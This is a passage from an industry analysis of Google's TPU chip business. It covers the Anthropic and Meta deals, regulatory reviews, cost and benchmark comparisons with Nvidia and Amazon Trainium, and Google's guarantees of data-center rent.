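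Other lenders carry some of the risk. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traces about $35 billion of debt to a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, so if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could bear most of the loss before the lenders did.

### Meta, OpenAI and other customers

Meta designs its own AI chips, buys Nvidia GPUs in very large numbers and competes with Google in advertising and AI. It still agreed in February 2026 to rent TPUs, in a multi-year deal that The Information reported was worth billions of dollars. Meta now also has TPUs in its own data centers. The Information had reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing installing them there in 2027, so they seem to have arrived early.

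Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta was also helping Google make TPUs work better with PyTorch, which Meta researchers created. Meta has a lot of PyTorch code, so this work also makes TPUs a more practical second source of chips for the company.

OpenAI's use of TPUs is less clear. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the company had begun renting TPUs to run ChatGPT. Within days OpenAI said that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to deploy them at scale. That November, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI still had not deployed any but had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to switch. The 30% is an analyst's estimate of private terms that outsiders can't check. The evidence through late 2025 suggests that OpenAI had tried TPUs and probably gained bargaining power from them, but was not a major user.

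Google has also named TPU users in finance and science. In April 2026 it said that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had built quantitative research software on TPUs, and that all 17 US Department of Energy national laboratories were using its "AI co-scientist," which runs on the chips. The laboratories are TPU customers only in a loose sense, since they use a Google program and may never choose a chip. Trading firms are more like the AI companies, because they train models on large amounts of data and have engineers who can adapt their code.

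Google put the number of TPU customers at about 100 in 2026, but they vary greatly in size. Anthropic may use a million chips, while a university group or a startup may rent a few dozen.

### How much Google and Anthropic depend on each other

Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors," which creates conflicts of interest that it finds hard to foresee or limit. It warns that these companies could put their own need for compute first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Pichai gave grounds for the first concern in July, when he said that Google's own frontier models come first when it allocates capacity. Anthropic also relies on these companies for sales. Their cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from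 11% in 2023.

Anthropic protects itself mainly by running Claude on three kinds of chip: TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it still called Amazon its primary training partner. AMD may become a fourth supplier, since it has agreed to buy Anthropic shares as it delivers its chips. The minimum Anthropic owes Google is about 14% of the $895.4 billion it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

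But that percentage understates the role of Google's technology. In the original filing, Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, and as much as $750 billion once leased chips were included. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with TPUs, so some of the difference, and possibly most of it, also pays for chips that Google designed. Using three kinds of chip protects Anthropic against a shortage or technical failure at one supplier and strengthens its position when it negotiates new contracts. It does much less to reduce the bills Anthropic has already agreed to pay, because moving work to another chip takes engineering time and doesn't release the company from the minimum payments.

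Google depends on Anthropic too. If Anthropic's entire minimum were included in Alphabet's latest reported backlog of $567.7 billion, it would make up about 21% of the total. The $200 billion from the earlier press report would make up 35%. The actual share could differ from both, because Google has already earned part of the minimum and some of the additional TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 may be in the backlog.

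If Anthropic ran into trouble, Google could lose revenue while its shares in Anthropic fell in value. Google would still have the chips in its own data centers, and as long as capacity is short, it could use them for its Gemini models or rent them to someone else. That would help protect Google if Anthropic failed for reasons of its own, such as customers preferring a rival's models. It would help much less in a general slump in demand for AI, when other customers would also be cutting back.

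The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the partnership along with those between Amazon and Anthropic and between Microsoft and OpenAI. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch clouds, limit rivals' access to computing power and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

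The US Department of Justice went further in November 2024, when it asked the court in its search monopoly case against Google to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected, and in March 2025 the department dropped the request and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

Google's shares still carry no vote, which supports the British decision. Its stake is also capped by contract at 14.99%, although Google can waive the cap. But a supplier can have influence without votes, through delivery dates, prices and conditions on financing, and the FTC staff's concerns were mostly about this kind of influence. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC study when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. There is no public evidence that Google has used its position to pressure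 Anthropic. The British decision and the FTC report, however, both came before the million-chip deal of October 2025. When the British authority decided, Google's announced investments in Anthropic were in the low billions of dollars, and the contract for at least $121.3 billion came more than a year later.

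## Competition with AWS Trainium and Nvidia-based clouds

Google's main advantage over clouds built on Nvidia chips is that it pays less for its hardware. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia charges about four times its costs, a gross margin of roughly 75%. Nvidia earns that margin on its GPUs and on much of the equipment around them, including processors, switches, network cards and cables. A cloud company that designs its own chip avoids that margin. Google still pays Broadcom a large margin, but mainly on the TPU chip rather than the whole system.

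### What a TPU costs its owner and its renter

Such comparisons usually use total cost of ownership, the full cost of a chip over its life, including purchase, power, building and upkeep. In November 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that this cost was about 44% lower for an Ironwood chip owned by Google than for Nvidia's GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. Ironwood has about 10% less peak compute, so the saving per unit of compute is closer to 38%.

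Google adds its own margin when it rents chips out. The analysts estimated that an outside renter could still pay up to 30% less per hour than a GB200 costs, and about 41% less than the newer GB300 costs. Their example was Anthropic paying $1.60 per chip-hour, which they placed at the low end of the prices they had heard. That price matches a five-year contract for the 600,000 chips they expected Anthropic to rent. A five-year term is plausible because Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in September 2026 that five-year commitments make up most of the value of its infrastructure contracts (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*).

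No chip reaches its peak speed in real work, so the saving also depends on how much of the peak a customer can use. Patel and colleagues assumed that Anthropic could use 40% of Ironwood's peak in training, against a typical 30% for the GB300, which would make useful compute 52% cheaper on Ironwood. They estimated that useful compute would cost the same on both chips if Anthropic used only 19% of Ironwood's peak. The 40% was a guess, and Anthropic employs former Google compiler specialists, so a team new to TPUs would probably use less of the peak.

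### A measured comparison

Better evidence came in September 2026, when SemiAnalysis published the first outside test of Ironwood on its InferenceX benchmark. SemiAnalysis served Qwen3.5 397B, a Chinese open-weight model, at 8-bit precision on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*). Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The costs below count both input and output tokens, so they are not comparable with the prices AI companies charge for output alone.

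| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, at 20 tokens per second per user | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |

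At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. Nvidia's chips were faster at most settings, so Ironwood's advantage came mainly from its lower hourly cost. Ironwood did best at 20 tokens per second, producing 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, but users waited longer for an answer to begin. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 could be cheaper.

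The test also left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Blackwell GPUs can calculate at 4-bit precision, which Ironwood can't, and Nvidia keeps its lead among customers who accept the small loss of quality. The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs, delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at mid-range response times when it used separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers. Google splits the work this way internally but had not yet optimized its software for outside customers to do so. Ibarra and colleagues expected Google to close the gap within months. They credited Google engineers with much of the tuning, and Google had chosen to optimize this model first, so customers with other models may get worse results.

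### Why a renter may not see the saving

The dollar figures in the benchmark rest on SemiAnalysis's estimate of what Ironwood costs a large AI laboratory that buys the chips. The analysts give $1.03 per chip-hour as Google's own cost, and comparing their results on the two cost bases implies about $1.21 for the buyer:

- Advantage over the B200 at Google's cost: 1.767 times as many tokens per dollar
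- Advantage at the buyer's cost: 1.504 times
- $1.03 × 1.767 / 1.504 = about $1.21 per chip-hour

Google's reported rental rate for Ironwood is $5.40 per chip-hour with a three-year commitment and $12.00 on demand. At $5.40, a million tokens cost about $0.81, compared with $0.181 at the owner's cost. B200 renters also pay more than the owner's cost, so the useful comparison is between the two chips' rental prices. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced about 86% as many tokens per hour as the B200, so renting it for this workload saves money only if its hourly price is below about 86% of the B200's.

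Google does not have to pass its savings on to customers. Kurian said that Google recovers the cost of its own chips in half the time it takes with GPUs, which suggests that it keeps a good part of those savings.

At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 8, 2026, Kurian said that Google offered 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference, and that this set it apart from other providers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. The same numbers had appeared in April as comparisons with earlier TPUs. *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) gave the 80% as the 8i's gain over the previous TPU generation, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a gain of "up to" 2.7 times for the 8t over Ironwood. Kurian was almost certainly repeating those figures, which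 don't measure how TPUs compare with Nvidia's or Amazon's chips, though a listener could easily think they do. Google still listed the 8t and 8i as "coming soon" in November.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon is Google's closest rival among cloud companies with their own AI chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, a few months before Google did the same with Ironwood. The specifications below come from the companies themselves.

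| | Google Ironwood | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit compute per chip | 4,614 teraflops | About 2,520 teraflops |
| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 144 GB |
| Largest group on fast direct links | 9,216 chips | 144 chips |
| Native software | JAX and XLA, with PyTorch through TorchTPU | Neuron, with PyTorch and JAX support |
| Use outside the company's own data centers | Sold as complete systems | Installed and run by AWS at a customer's site |

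A Trainium chip is smaller, so the comparison depends on price per unit of work. AWS advertised the previous generation, Trainium2, as having 30 to 40% better price-performance than its own machines with Nvidia's H200 GPUs. Because it uses a rival's chip as the baseline, this claim is more useful to a buyer than Google's comparison with older TPUs. However, the figure comes from AWS itself, and the H200 is older than the Blackwell chips in the SemiAnalysis test.

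Anthropic is the largest known outside customer for both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centers with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and said Anthropic would use more than a million by the end of the year. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's million TPUs, because an Ironwood TPU has about three and a half times the peak 8-bit compute of a Trainium2. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, but as of late 2025 it had only tested TPUs.

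Moving code from Nvidia chips to Trainium or to TPUs takes similar work. Amazon's Neuron software compiles standard PyTorch models, but teams have to rewrite hand-tuned GPU routines, as they do for TPUs. Amazon has been slower than Google to sell its chips outright. Under its AI Factories program, AWS installs Trainium or Nvidia machines in a customer's data center and operates them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in April 2026 that the company might sell racks of its chips to other companies in the future.

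Kurian told the Goldman Sachs audience that Google's TPU business was "more than twice that of the next-largest hyperscaler." (Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest clouds.) He gave no figures and did not say whether he meant rental revenue, signed contracts or the value of all the chips, including those Google uses itself. The choice of measure can make a large difference. Jassy put the annual revenue rate of Amazon's chip business at more than $20 billion, but at about $50 billion if it were counted as a chip company that sells to AWS. Both figures include Amazon's general-purpose processors.

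Anthropic buys from both Google and Amazon, so Kurian's claim can be partly checked against its contracts. Its minimum commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11 billion a year to Amazon, a ratio of 1.5. Including the estimated $125 to $150 billion of additional TPU capacity brings the total for TPUs to 2.2 to 2.5 times Amazon's minimum, though part of that money goes to Google's partners. The claim is plausible for contracts signed, but public information isn't sufficient to confirm it. It also doesn't cover Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, because Nvidia is not a hyperscaler.

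### Selling TPUs outside Google's cloud

Companies that build on Nvidia chips can run their code on dozens of clouds, but until 2026 those that built on TPUs could rent them only from Google. Google has since begun to sell complete TPU systems, including chips, networking and software, for use outside Google.

The first TPU systems Google sold reached customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, did not name the customers, and said in July that the company had recognized only a small amount of revenue from these sales and expected more in 2027. By October, Kurian was calling system sales "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google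 Cloud's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, but the vast majority still came from the rental platform.

In August, Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts' worth of systems between July and December 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. He put revenue at $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. The full-year revenue forecast for 2027 is almost three times Google Cloud's entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and he made it when deliveries had barely begun.

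Google also sells through other cloud providers. One is Crux AI, a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone in which Google holds a minority stake. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that Alphabet's quarterly report lists a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, about 3% of the company's backlog. Counting this future revenue is normal accounting for a joint venture, but because Google partly owns Crux AI, the contract is weaker evidence of independent demand than a sale to an unrelated company would be.

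Oracle is a more independent buyer. On October 27, 2026, it announced that it would offer TPUs in its own cloud, with the first installations in 2027. Deutscher (2026), in *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, describes this as the first time Google has supplied the chips to another hyperscaler. The TPUs will keep Google's direct links and optical switches, while Oracle's own network will connect them to its storage and databases. Oracle is also adding chips from Cerebras and OpenAI to its cloud.

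### How Google guarantees other companies' rent

TPUs outside Google's cloud need buildings with a lot of electric power. Former cryptocurrency miners often have the power but need loans to build data centers. Lenders are wary because the tenants tend to be young companies and a data-center lease typically runs for 15 years or more, while the chips are useful for four or five. Google solves this by guaranteeing the tenants' rent.

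An early example involved TeraWulf, a cryptocurrency miner with a large site in New York State, and Fluidstack, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips). The arrangement works like this:

1. Fluidstack signs a long lease with TeraWulf and promises to pay the rent.
2. Google promises to cover the rent if Fluidstack can't pay. In August 2025 its guarantee at this site reached about $3.2 billion, and in return it received the right to acquire about 14% of TeraWulf.
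3. TeraWulf borrows money to build. The lender can rely on Google's credit as well as Fluidstack's, so it accepts a lower interest rate.
4. Fluidstack runs the equipment, collects money from its own customer and pays TeraWulf. Google pays nothing, and its exposure shrinks as Fluidstack pays.
5. If Fluidstack defaults, Google takes over the payments. It can then use the building itself or sublet it.

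Suppose Google has guaranteed a tenant's rent of $100 million a year for ten years, and the tenant fails after four. Google would owe $600 million over the remaining six years. If it sublet the building for $70 million a year, its loss would fall to $180 million. According to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, Google can also end a guarantee early with a single payment under some conditions, and some guarantees cover electricity as well as rent.

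Patel and colleagues give speed as another reason for Google to use guarantees. Google could lease the buildings itself, but agreeing on a master contract with a new data-center supplier can take up to three years, and neoclouds move faster.

The guarantees have grown quickly. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, puts them at $6.5 billion in September 2025. A year later, Alphabet reported a total of $98.5 billion in guarantees of all kinds:

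- $48.0 billion of signed data-center guarantees
- $27.7 billion of data-center guarantees promised but not yet signed, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI
- $22.8 billion of other guarantees, mainly for power equipment

The last item, guarantees worth $5.7 billion at the end of 2025, has little to do with selling TPUs. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* explains that these guarantees help suppliers buy equipment with long delivery times for Google's own future power contracts. Alphabet doesn't name the tenants it covers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $48.0 billion is for buildings with TPUs.

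Google is likely to pay far less than the $98.5 billion, since most tenants would have to fail for it to owe anything close to that. But tenants would probably fail around the same time, because a slump in demand for AI would hurt many of them at once. The slump would also make it hard for Google to find anyone to sublet the buildings. With Crux AI, Google could lose money as supplier, part-owner and guarantor at the same time.

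### Obstacles, and how Google answers them

Nvidia has invested in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale, and Patel and colleagues argue that these companies avoid rival chips to protect their supply of Nvidia's newest ones. They describe this as an incentive and cite no contract that forbids TPUs. Google first got around this problem by working with Fluidstack and the former miners. By July 2026 it was also trying to win over neoclouds that had built their businesses around Nvidia, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026).

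Nvidia could respond by cutting prices. With a 75% gross margin, it could charge 30% less and still keep a margin of about 64%. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia prefers to invest in AI laboratories, because a price cut would lower its margins and alarm its shareholders. An investment in one large customer works like a discount for that customer alone. If many smaller customers also began switching to TPUs, Nvidia would have more reason to cut prices generally, and Ironwood's advantage for renters could disappear.

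Google's position is awkward too, because it buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. In April 2026 it said it would be among the first to offer machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, in groups of up to 80,000 GPUs in one data center. Renting out Nvidia chips brings in customers who are unwilling to rewrite their code, and Google earns money from them while it tries to sell them TPUs. But it also gives Google a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia, which it is trying to displace.

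Selling TPUs outside Google's cloud could also draw customers away from it. A company that gets TPUs from Oracle or installs them in its own building may buy its storage, databases and security software elsewhere. Kurian replies that outside sales reach customers Google could not otherwise serve, and that TPU customers usually start on Google Cloud. He adds that a TPU system includes software and networking, so Google earns more than the price of a chip.

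The margins partly support the concern. Nowak expects Google to earn a 30% gross margin on TPU systems, before costs such as research and sales staff. Google Cloud as a whole had an operating margin of 36% in the third quarter of 2026, after those costs. Google therefore probably makes less profit on a chip it sells than on one it rents out, although the buyer pays for the building and power. While chips are scarce, outside sales make most sense when Google has more TPUs than its powered data centers can hold.
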